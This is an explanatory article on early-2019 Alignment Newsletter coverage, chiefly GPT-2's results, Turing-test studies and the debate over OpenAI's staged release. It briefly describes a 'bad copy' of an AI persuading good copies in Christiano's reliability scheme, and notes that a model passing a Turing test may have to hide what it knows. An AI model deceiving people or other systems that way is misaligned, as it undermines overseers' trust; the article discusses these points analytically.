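# The Alignment Newsletter in early 2019: GPT-2 and Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

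## What did the Alignment Newsletter publish in February 2019?

The Alignment Newsletter (AN) was a weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people actually want. Rohin Shah founded it in 2018, when he was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and within a year most researchers in the field were reading it. Two of the works it covered in early 2019 drew particular attention. In February, Shah covered GPT-2, a language model that the company OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word of Internet text, in AN #46. Six weeks earlier, in AN #40 on 8 January, he had highlighted Eric Drexler's book-length report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence arises from many task-specific AI systems and not from a single agent.

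### How the newsletter worked

The first issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah himself and one test recipient. A public announcement brought the list to 141 subscribers by the second issue, and it had 889 by 5 April 2019, according to *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2019). Shah estimated that AI safety researchers could account for at most 100 to 200 of them, and he did not really know who the others were. When he looked up 25 random subscribers, six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find another five.

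Each issue opened with a few highlights and then sorted the rest under headings such as technical alignment, AI strategy and policy, and other progress in AI. Some entries were only links, but most of the substantial ones had a summary followed by an opinion under the reviewer's name, which kept a paper's claims separate from the reviewer's view of them. Shah considered these opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter". He argued that authors tend to believe their own ideas matter, and that a researcher who had not done the work could judge its importance more impartially. All the summaries went into a public spreadsheet, which Shah and others could search for old papers.

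By early 2019, Richard Ngo was helping Shah by writing many of the summaries of conceptual and policy work, and Dan Hendrycks was writing about robustness and benchmarks. Each issue took the three of them 15 to 20 hours in total, most of it Shah's time. Shah worried somewhat about information cascades, in which people in a field become too confident in a belief because everyone else got it from the same source. He thought the risk was small because each issue covered so much that readers would remember few individual ideas. Still, the opinions published in February 2019 were quick reactions, often to work only a week or two old, and they reached nearly everyone in the field.

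The newsletter grew for a few more years. By September 2019 it had eight active summarisers, optional pay for everyone who helped, and Georg Arndt as its new publisher, according to *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Shah's group at Berkeley. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) reports 2,443 subscribers, though the share who opened a typical issue had fallen from just over half to about 39%. Shah later moved to DeepMind and kept writing most of the content, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Issues then became less frequent. AN #172 was titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and AN #173, from July 2022, is the last in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* index (2018). Hendrycks now co-writes the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which assumes no technical background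 and was still coming out in November 2026.

### Proxies and preferences: AN #44 and #45

AN #44 appeared on 6 February 2019. Its lead item was a question from Scott Garrabrant about whether Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimises for the proxy, works differently under gradient descent than under random search. Garrabrant usually pictured optimisation as random search, which draws N points and keeps the one with the highest score, so that a larger N means stronger optimisation. Engineers instead train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one candidate step by step in whatever direction improves its score. Shah doubted that Goodhart's law works differently when the two searches are equally powerful, but he expected gradient descent to cause more trouble in practice because it is far more powerful than any feasible random search.

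The other highlight, Transformer-XL, introduced readers to the kind of network behind GPT-2 two weeks before Shah wrote about GPT-2. A Transformer processes text using attention. For each word, it computes how relevant the other words are and takes a weighted average of the information they hold. Engineers had been cutting long documents into segments of N words, so the network couldn't connect words further apart than that. Transformer-XL passes a summary of its internal state from one segment to the next, so it can use information from earlier segments. Shah thought built-in structure of this sort generally helps when data and computing power are scarce. He expected it to matter less as both grew and larger Transformers could read longer segments.

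The issue also included a proposal for "reliability amplification" by Paul Christiano, then one of the field's most influential theorists. Christiano hoped to build a capable AI system out of many copies of a weaker, trustworthy one. If each copy fails with a small probability ε, the chance that at least one fails grows with the number of copies. But if three copies choose each action together, the chance that two or more of them fail is only about 3ε². A majority vote would therefore cut the failure rate from ε to about 3ε² if every question had a single right answer.

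Good answers can differ, so three copies may return three different answers. Picking one at random doesn't reduce the risk, because a bad copy is present with probability of about 3ε and is picked a third of the time, which gives ε again. The scheme works only if the two good copies can recognise each other as good. The copies must also have similar ability, because a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others. Shah explained this reasoning but said he was "pretty confused" about what problem the technique was meant to solve.

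AN #45 followed in mid-February. Shah led it with his own research, which he and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had presented in a blog post on 12 February. They proposed that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an AI system can learn something about human preferences just by observing the world's current state.

Their example is a vase standing upright on a table. A standing vase is easy to knock over and does not right itself. If people had wanted vases broken, or had not cared, someone would probably have knocked this one over by now, so the fact that it is still standing is evidence that somebody has been taking care.

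To turn this into a method, one considers every candidate reward function R (a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person would like them) and asks how likely the present state s would be if a person had been acting on R for some time. Each candidate then receives weight in proportion to that likelihood:

P(R | s) ∝ P(s | R)

In an invented example, a person who values the vase leaves it standing with probability 0.9, an indifferent person with probability 0.1, and a person who wants it broken with probability 0. If all three types are equally likely at first, seeing an intact vase changes their probabilities to 90%, 10% and 0%. But if the person walked in a moment ago, even an indifferent one would probably not have hit the vase yet, so the intact vase is only weak evidence of what the person wants.

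Shah and Krasheninnikov called their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that a human has been acting for a fixed number of steps, choosing better actions more often than worse ones, and infers the human's preferences from the result. They intended it to repair reward functions that leave something out. A robot rewarded only for crossing the room has no reason to go around the vase, but the inferred preference gives it one. The algorithm corrected a faulty reward function in a few gridworlds, small simulated environments laid out in squares.

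Shah himself commented that inferring preferences from a single state requires a good model of how the world behaves and a good set of features, meaning the properties of the world that preferences might be about. A system that does not know how easily vases fall learns nothing from seeing one upright. He pointed out that researchers were already working on learning both the model and the features. A gridworld is simple enough for its designers to supply them, however, so the experiments support the logic of the inference more than its use in a real house. AN #45 did not include a second opinion. In his retrospective, Shah named this as a weakness of the format, because nobody with a fresh perspective assessed the posts he had written himself.

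In the same issue, John Wentworth's explanation of Goodhart's law also relied on the premise that people have already optimised the world. He argued that the law causes problems so often because people are usually near a point where they cannot get more of one good thing without giving up some of another, so pushing hard on any single measure makes the rest worse. Shah agreed, and added that a crude proxy would probably work quite well in an unoptimised environment.

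A week later, in AN #46, Shah summarised several posts by Stuart Armstrong that raised a harder problem for the vase method. People are not fully rational, so the state of a room reflects its owners' mistakes as well as their wishes. Earlier work had shown that no one can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour without making further assumptions. Armstrong imagined someone who will pay $1 or $3 for the same chocolate bar, depending on whether they have just seen the figure $0.01 or $100. The same person will pay $1 or $3 depending on whether the bar has nuts. Most people would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste, though the behaviour is alike in both cases. Armstrong suggested a simple rule that could separate them, which counts information towards a preference only if it passes through the person's model of the world. Shah accepted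 that it is possible to infer the preferences of humans in particular. He thought this more likely to succeed if an AI system learned implicitly how to think about human preferences, since any assumption researchers wrote down by hand would be wrong somewhere.

Both of these issues mentioned Drexler's report briefly. AN #44 listed Peter McCluskey's essay *Drexler on AI Risk*, and Shah referred readers back to his own January summary. In AN #45 Ngo summarised a talk by Ben Garfinkel, who had examined the usual arguments for giving priority to work on superintelligent AI and found that several rested on little research. Ngo thought the talk "eminently reasonable" and complained of a lack of good public debate about the field's basic ideas. He saw signs of improvement in the past few months, including Drexler's report and three series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion.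 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the report in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) on 25 February, with links to discussions by McCluskey, Ngo and Shah.

### Accidents, misuse and structure: AN #46 and #47

Language models had been approaching human scores for some months. In AN #45, Hendrycks reported that the gap between people and the best models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, was down to 4.7%, and he called many such datasets nearly "solved". AN #46, dated 22 February, opened with GPT-2, whose results Shah found impressive. He reported that OpenAI was withholding the model for fear of misuse, but said he had not followed the dispute that followed closely enough to summarise it.

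When Shah published his retrospective on the newsletter in April, a commenter asked what rules it should have for hazardous information, and what it had done about GPT-2. Shah replied that it covered only public documents, so the problem hardly arose. The commenter countered that a digest read by so many researchers could amplify something that should never have been published. Shah agreed that the amplification was strong among safety researchers, but he thought dangerous information did most harm when it spread beyond them.

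*Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*, an article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, appeared below GPT-2 in the highlights. People who worry about AI usually think of either misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, or accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this leaves out structure, the way AI changes the surroundings and incentives of everyone involved. For example, AI might create a winner-take-all contest or blur the line between offensive and defensive actions. Under such pressure, even competent and well-meaning leaders may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more people working on AI policy, especially social scientists and historians, and serious thought about shared norms and institutions.

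Ngo, who wrote the summary, liked the article but thought "structural problem" was too broad a category. Practically anything can count as one, he wrote, which makes it harder to direct attention to threats to human survival. He also thought "accidents" was the wrong word for the behavior of an AI system that works against people on purpose, and had objected to Garfinkel's use of it in the previous issue. Shah added a note to explain why the piece was in the highlights. Many of its examples were familiar, he wrote, but its way of thinking was new and useful. Thinking about incentives rather than agency means looking at the whole chain of causes that led to the damage, instead of looking for the person or machine that did it.

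Both points seem right, and they concern different uses of the scheme. "Structure" is too loose to help much in deciding which dangers deserve the most effort. But it does help people explain how a disaster might come about when no one meant harm and no machine malfunctioned, which a search for culprits would miss.

AN #47 came out between 3 and 11 March, so only #44, #45 and #46 belong to February. But #47 led with Ngo's summary of Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which OpenAI had announced on 19 February together with a plan to hire social scientists full time. The paper repeated the call for social scientists in more technical terms. One approach to alignment is to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and have an AI system act on that model. But people's answers are limited and biased, and they often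 contradict one another. Irving and Askell wanted experts in human cognition to design experiments that would show how to get better answers.

Their main case was debate, a proposed safety technique in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Whether it works depends largely on the judge. Researchers can begin to study how well people judge debates without training, whether they can learn to do it better, and whether the rules of the debate can make judging easier. They can do this with human debaters, long before any AI system is able to take part.

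The argument assumes that questions about human values have correct answers, perhaps the ones people would endorse with full information and unlimited time to think. It does not require an AI system to find them every time, as long as the system can tell when it is unsure and do nothing. Doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops steering mid-journey, but the paper argued that it would prevent the worst long-term catastrophes. Ngo found the proposal sensible and thought much of it would apply to any safety method that relies on human judgement. He was less sure how much experiments with human debaters could reveal about debaters far more persuasive than any human.

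## What did Shah make of GPT-2's results?

Shah was surprised that OpenAI had achieved GPT-2's results with only about ten times the data and ten times the model size it had used before. He thought the results strongly supported the idea that a system can become generally capable by learning from enough varied data, without anyone teaching it particular tasks. He also saw some evidence that machines would pass the Turing test before anyone built general AI. Later evidence has mostly supported him, although today's models owe their abilities to more than learning to predict words.

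### Learning tasks by predicting words

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a Transformer, to estimate the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Researchers call this unsupervised learning because nobody has to label the data. To write new text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats.

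Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that a model can learn many other skills this way because ordinary web pages are full of demonstrations of them. One page in their collection quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum". A model that has learned some French will be better at predicting "parfum" there. Likewise, a model that can answer a question will be better at predicting the text that follows the question.

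The alternative was to build a labelled dataset for every task. The two most ambitious attempts so far had combined 10 and 17 pairs of datasets and training objectives, and Radford and colleagues suspected that a general system might need hundreds or thousands. In his summary, Shah put the number at hundreds of thousands. Either would be too many to make by hand, so the training text had to be varied enough to contain the tasks. The researchers collected pages from Reddit links with at least 3 karma (Reddit's score for users' votes), a rough sign that people had found them worthwhile. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, which many tests draw on, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

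Shah used summarising as an example of how to get GPT-2 to do a particular task. People online often write "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary of a long post, so the most likely continuation of a news article that ends with "TL;DR:" is a summary. Radford and colleagues added those characters to the end of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, let GPT-2 write 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and kept the first three sentences. The resulting summaries are called zero-shot because GPT-2 was not trained on pairs of articles and summaries.

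The output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars had crashed. It averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the prompt did change what the model was doing, even though the model summarized badly.

### Record predictions, weak performance elsewhere

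GPT-2 was much better at language modelling, the task it was trained on. It set new records on seven of eight datasets without training on any of them. One was LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 got 63.2% right, while the previous record was 59.2% and people get more than 95%. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where the sentences are shuffled, which removes the long-range connections that GPT-2 was good at using.

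On other tasks, Radford and colleagues found that it usually did far worse than specialised systems:

| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | ROUGE average | 21.4 | 32.8 for the best specialised system |
| English to French | BLEU | 5 | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
| French to English | BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best unsupervised system |
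| Factual questions | Exact answers | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that search documents |
| Questions about a supplied text | F1 | 55 | About 89 for people |

BLEU compares a translation with a human one, and F1 measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one. The reading score of 55 matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 examples. The translation scores were poor, but it was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because the researchers had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. For translation and factual questions, they put a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the network itself.

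Radford and colleagues also checked whether GPT-2's training data contained material from the tests. On average, 3.2% of the eight-token sequences in common test sets appeared in the training data. Excluding every LAMBADA example with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so memorised test passages do not explain that result. They still judged its zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice.

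Shah wrote that GPT-2 performed far worse than specialised systems on these tasks, and that OpenAI had picked some of the published samples by hand. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the samples on popular subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. Others were repetitive or described fires burning under water.

### Was it really one order of magnitude?

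GPT-2 had 1,542 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 13 times as many as the 117 million in OpenAI's earlier model, GPT. OpenAI said the amount of data also grew more than tenfold. Shah's "single order of magnitude" is therefore correct for both. But the computing power needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text processed. If both models went through their data the same number of times, GPT-2 needed over a hundred times as much computing power as GPT. An increase that large would make the result less surprising.

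The researchers also trained a 117-million-parameter version on the new data, which helps separate the effect of size from that of data. This small model beat earlier records on four of the ten measures used across the eight datasets, and the full model beat them on nine. Better data may explain some of GPT-2's success, but size mattered too. Across tasks, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in parameters brought a similar gain.

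In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, reported in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that increasing the size had continued to bring benefits, which surprised him and most observers. GPT-2's improvement now looks like an early step in a long trend.

### From prediction to general ability

Branwen hypothesised that once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour by training larger versions on more data. Branwen's essay, which Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter in July 2021 (AN #156), explains why a simple aim such as predicting text might eventually require knowledge and reasoning.

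A model that predicts text one character at a time from a set of 64 starts by guessing at random, which gives an error of 6 bits per character, since 2⁶ = 64. Learning how common each letter is cuts the error to 4 or 5 bits, and learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the model has learned grammar and some meaning, but someone in its story may be alive in one sentence and dead in the next. People's error is about 0.7 bits, though that figure is very uncertain.

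Most of what we call intelligence lies in the last few fractions of a bit, because any particular piece of knowledge helps only rarely. For example, a model needs arithmetic to finish a sentence about someone who has six eggs and finds fourteen more, but few sentences require it. The model will learn such things only after it has exhausted the easier ways to improve. On text8, a test made from Wikipedia, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models scored 1.17 bits per character and the largest 0.98. If Branwen is right, even this improvement of 0.19 bits could represent a great deal of learning.

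Shah called this "easily the most important hypothesis relevant to AI forecasting" and found it "a bit shocking" how few people took it seriously. He thought it had mainly led AI safety researchers to expect powerful AI sooner. It had not changed their work much, although he knew three or four who had switched topics because of it.

Many people were still doubtful. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, Branwen recalled that the paper had met with "much scoffing". The sceptical post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast has failed, since the models of late 2026 write complex software, do original mathematics and work for long periods with little supervision. A single model does all of this, which also challenges Drexler's picture of specialised services.

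We can't tell from these models whether prediction alone would have been enough, because developers now add several kinds of training after it. They usually start by training the model on examples of good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing the text. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to favour the kind people prefer. They also use it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning, and much of the improvement comes from the extra time it can usefully spend on each problem.

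All these methods start from a network that has already learned a lot by predicting text. Reinforcement learning would have little to reinforce if the model never produced a good answer. Shah was right that unsupervised learning could provide the basis for general ability, but GPT-2 could not show how much further training a useful system would need.

The later training also weakens a conclusion that Shah drew in AN #156. He thought a model's training objective mattered much less than its dataset, so studying the reward function would probably reveal little about the systems people actually built. One commenter defended this by arguing that choosing an objective takes tens of bits of information, while a dataset contains millions. Another replied that some objectives might still make a safe model far more likely. Shah's conclusion made sense for models trained only to predict text, but rewards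 now shape much of what the leading models do.

### Passing for human

Shah took GPT-2 as some evidence that the Turing test is not "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could pass it without being a general AI. He did not explain his reasoning, but GPT-2's fluency was well ahead of its other abilities. It could write a coherent page but answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly. The evidence was thin, since continuing a passage is much easier than holding a conversation with someone who is trying to tell whether you are a machine.

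Much better evidence came from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025 and described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. If judges cannot tell the two apart, they should pick the machine as the person about half the time.

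Two models passed when told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew Internet culture. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. When the models had only a brief instruction to convince the judge they were human, their scores fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, which suggests that most judges were paying attention. In a second experiment with 15-minute conversations, OpenAI's newer GPT-5 won 59% and LLaMa 56%.

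Both the low and the high scores support Shah's point. GPT-4o, a far more capable system than ELIZA, won only 21% of its games with the brief instruction. The longer instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more capable. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and more often made small talk. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they noticed that a witness did not know something, so a capable model may have to hide what it knows. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which is different from how intelligent it is.

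*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports 36 games with no time limit in which Finnish judges tried to spot ChatGPT 5.2. Their final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers had predicted that the judges would do better than chance, and one might expect machines to do worse in a less widely spoken language. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer 23 times but were right only twice. With so few games, the result doesn't rule out that the judges would be right two times in three over a longer series. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it.

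The gap is closing outside conversation too. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including describing images and estimating colours.

Shah's prediction was correct for five-minute Turing tests, the length Turing suggested. LLaMa-3.1-405B passed even though it lacked many of the abilities that models have gained since. Expert judges with several hours might still expose weaknesses that these experiments missed, and passing such a test could require much broader ability.

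## Should OpenAI have withheld GPT-2?

In AN #46, Shah wrote that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-2 was unusual for research but in line with its charter. People had been arguing about the decision on Twitter for days. Shah hadn't followed the argument closely and took no side in that issue of the newsletter.

Evidence from the next nine months suggests that GPT-2 was a less immediate threat than OpenAI had feared, and that withholding it delayed a public copy by about six months. A better argument for the decision was that researchers needed practice at withholding their work before someone built a truly dangerous system.

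### Four models in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, along with a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. In its charter, written nearly a year earlier, OpenAI had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and it thought GPT-2 might be an early case. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months.

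| Date in 2019 | Model size (parameters) | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A more accurate detector |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but the models are the same.

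OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in its May update. MIT Technology Review treated this as a change of stance, and the February post supports that reading, since in it OpenAI promised a further discussion but did not commit to releasing larger models. However, OpenAI's follow-up study, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), described staged release as the process the company had chosen from the start.

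OpenAI's case had three premises: GPT-2 would make deceptive text cheaper to produce, withholding it would slow down anyone trying to copy it, and people would use the extra time to prepare. There would be nothing to prepare for if the threat weren't real, and no time to prepare if anyone could copy the model in a week.

### Would GPT-2 make deception cheaper?

OpenAI worried that people could use GPT-2 for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. Many academics thought the model was nothing special and suspected a bid for publicity, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai and helped develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that GPT-2 involved no great technical advance. But every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it,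 and he thought it could greatly increase the scale of disinformation campaigns. Packt Hub reported a different objection from AI Village, a group that works on AI security, which agreed that people should lock up truly dangerous AI, but only after verifying the threat.

OpenAI had not measured the threat in February. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch later tested how believable GPT-2's news stories were. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. However, a person had picked out the better samples, which takes time and therefore money.

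Kreps and McCain then ran a test without a human editor. GPT-2 continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model size, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, stories from the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, those from the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and those from the full model 6.91.

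OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing the full model that the difference between it and the 774-million-parameter model was too small to be statistically significant. But this comparison shows only how much the full model added over the 774-million-parameter one. It would not have justified releasing the 774-million-parameter model, which did clearly better than the next smaller one. The experiment also used a single news event and had no score for a real article to compare with the full model's 6.91.

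The readers' comments are more worrying than their scores. One person noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many others explained errors away, or noticed the lack of sources but still called the story credible because it sounded plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said that a machine had written the story.

Sarah Constantin had expected something similar. Her essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), summarised in AN #47, argued that GPT-2 could already pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". Its samples seemed normal to her when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated, she found unicorns with one horn in one sentence and four in the next, a morning mist that cleared as day turned to dusk, and a sample of John F. Kennedy's brain taken from his chest. Some of her acquaintances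 could not find any mistakes even when she asked them to look. She feared that it would become very easy to fool people, but hoped they might also learn to notice when they weren't really reading, and she advised them to treat any passage they had not understood as one they had not read.

Shah had noticed a version of this in himself. He quickly began skimming GPT-2's samples without taking anything in. But he felt as though he had decided the text had nothing to offer, which seemed fine if the aim was to avoid fake news. He found the effect more interesting as evidence of the difference between effortless pattern matching and slower, more accurate reasoning.

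Shah's reply is reassuring only about readers who absorb nothing when they skim. Kreps and McCain's respondents absorbed the stories, and some believed them despite seeing the mistakes. Shah also knew that a machine had written the samples, which someone reading a fake article would not know.

Believable text doesn't necessarily make a campaign cheaper, though. Solaiman and colleagues found it still hard to get convincing messages out of GPT-2 consistently without a lot of human supervision. They also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who knew little about machine learning. That talk had died down by mid-May. By November they had seen no one write code for spam or phishing with it, and they concluded that less skilled attackers were not as immediate a threat as they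 had thought. They could not observe criminal groups or governments nearly as well.

More capable attackers could have made use of GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. Each version soon picked up its ideology's vocabulary and produced fairly consistent propaganda. OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could be misused, but in 2019 there was little sign that anyone thought misusing it was worth the effort.

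### How hard was it to copy?

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first. Howard estimated the cost of doing so. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so he assumed it would take 80 processors a month. Renting a server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers came to roughly $50,000. He doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

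His guess was good. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the cost of the original training run at about $43,000, in a comment reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The run used 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week.

Howard objected that a bill of $100,000 keeps out small organisations, but a foreign government that wants to influence an election can easily pay it. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skills and resources. Howard also thought that the hardest part of developing a technology is usually showing that it can be done, and OpenAI had already shown that publicly.

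Enough computing power did not guarantee a good copy of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours on a full-size copy, using free computing time from Google, and announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his copy was far worse. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word, its perplexity was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Leahy came to doubt that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had released, though he thought the faults would be easy to fix.

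In August, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models succeeded in replicating GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that this cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a model that other researchers had built to generate and detect fake news, and made their own version of OpenAI's dataset. Their model was about as good as GPT-2 on most of the tests they tried, and they published it. They argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many people could do the same, and that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

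That month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Withholding the model had therefore kept a good full-size copy from the public for about six months. OpenAI withheld its own copy for more than two months after that, when doing so had much less benefit. The lack of visible misuse by November also counts against the original fears, since anyone could have used the Brown model by then.

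### Did anyone use the time to prepare?

Howard compared the decision to disclosing a software flaw. Someone who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details, and an attack that gives them no chance to prepare is called a "zero-day". Howard did not want AI researchers to accept zero-days, which was a reason to delay GPT-2's release. But he believed that the only practical defence against machine-written propaganda was to use the same tools to identify and answer it, and that this would work best if a large community had them. He ended by saying he did not know whether it was right to release GPT-2, which would bring misuse sooner, or to withhold it, which would leave people with fewer defences.

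Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing AI research can help people misuse it and can also help others guard against misuse. Comparing AI research with software may make a delay in publication look more useful than it is, because a company can often fix a software flaw with an update, but an update can't make readers less credulous. A few months' warning helps only if somebody can build a defence in that time.

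The obvious candidate was a program to detect GPT-2's writing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple detector that looked at single words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for the smallest model, but only 74% for the full one. OpenAI then trained a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to write text, and it was right about 95% of the time for the full model.

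That is still too low for a detector to be used alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website. A detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts by people, so about five in six accusations would be false. OpenAI thought a practical system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. At that accuracy, about one in eleven accusations on the same website would be false.

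Short passages and text from a fine-tuned model were harder to classify. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed most of their synthetic propaganda. They argued that Grover was still useful because it hardly ever flagged human writing, so an account with even 1% or 2% of its posts flagged would deserve suspicion. But that works only if Grover flags far fewer than 1% of human-written posts, since otherwise an innocent account would look just as suspicious.

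The work on detectors also weakens Howard's argument that defenders need the model itself. Grover's developers had argued that the best defence against a model that writes fake news is the same model. But OpenAI found that RoBERTa was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of similar size. RoBERTa did need samples of GPT-2's writing to train on, and training on samples from the small models worked poorly for detecting text from the large ones. However, OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May, so defenders could get much of what they needed for detection without the full model.

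OpenAI did give some outside researchers access to the model, through agreements with Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin to study disinformation, extremism, bias and detection. Its standard terms required researchers to send an update every four weeks and a draft 30 days before submitting any paper to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. Each agreement took a lot of negotiation, so this was a slow way to prepare the "broader community" that Howard had in mind. Still, most of what OpenAI learned about GPT-2's credibility and its use for propaganda came from these partners, though the delay produced no reliable defence.

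### Practice for a more dangerous model

Leahy changed his mind about publishing after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. An earlier hour-long conversation with three OpenAI researchers had not convinced him, but Shlegeris persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than the model. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be used to waiting and to respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy had not decided that GPT-2 was dangerous. He still stood by most of his original arguments and called his decision "mostly symbolic".

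There is a good reason to want a shared norm. When several groups can publish the same thing, it takes only one to make it public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. If each of n groups has an independent probability p of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the probability that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 67%. One cautious company can do little to reduce that, but groups can reduce it a lot by talking to each other and giving weight to each other's doubts. The same norm can also suppress useful work if the doubts are mistaken, which most hurts people who can't afford to build their own models.

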